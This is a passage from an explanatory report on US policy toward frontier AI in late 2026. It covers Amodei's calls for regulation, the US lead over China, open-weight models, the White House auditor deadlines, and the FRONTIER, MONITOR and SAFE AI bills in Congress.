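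A company close to the frontier could still suffer, because it would have to pay for assessments and admit evaluators just as it was catching up. Regulators might also rely on the leading companies for expertise and staff, and so write tests that suit those companies' models. Congress could reduce this risk by paying for independent testers. The risk is a reason to be careful about who writes the standards, but it doesn't show that the dangers are invented or that companies would slow down enough without a law.

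### China and open models

A US law would not bind Chinese developers. Parekh reports that Amodei estimates American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of China. If the lead is nine months and a US law delays American companies by four, the lead shrinks to five months, assuming Chinese developers keep their pace.

That assumption may be wrong. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that a domestic slowdown would slow China too, because its companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. If Chinese companies lost two months, the American lead would shrink only to seven months. *America First* also questions whether China would overtake the United States without a global agreement. The answer depends on how much Chinese progress relies on American work, which nobody has measured well.

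Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agreed that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but found Amodei's claim about the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". A small advantage in models may not produce military dominance, since manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. Bauschard also asked how China would react if the United States sought an overwhelming advantage. Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety, but he also supports three bills in Congress to tighten US control over chips, so Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that a proposal to slow down is another way to keep China behind. Bauschard still welcomed an incident hotline, which would let the two countries share warnings even with little trust.

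Lifland thinks Amodei relies too little on international agreement. In Lifland's view, making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and no American lead is that long. If Amodei is right that a year or two would be enough, the United States might come close to that goal alone.

Open-weight models raise a similar difficulty, both inside and outside the United States. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no regulator can impose a waiting period on every copy. Lehane expected open models to come increasingly close to the frontier of September 2026, but also wrote that most do not compete at the frontier and that safety rules should not become "open-weights policy by another name". Open models can approach the September 2026 level and still trail the leading models, because the frontier moves. But if a model's capabilities make it dangerous, it remains dangerous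 after better models appear, and rules that cover only the current leaders would not cover it.

### Washington in early December

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's November proposals were coolly received outside Anthropic. The administration preferred voluntary commitments. On September 29, companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Amodei wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the White House said on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls were due by January 31, 2027. Auditors could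 help verify a slowdown, but none of these deadlines requires the companies to slow down.

Congress had passed no law on frontier AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) described three major proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

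Under the MONITOR Act, a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable if their models harmed third parties through unintended actions. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grew.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had gone further in September with a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

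The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Amodei asked for, but most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law. Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress in January. Even if they passed the act that month and the president signed it, most of it would take effect in mid-2028, more than a year after Anthropic's systems might, by the company's estimate, be able to do the work of large research teams.
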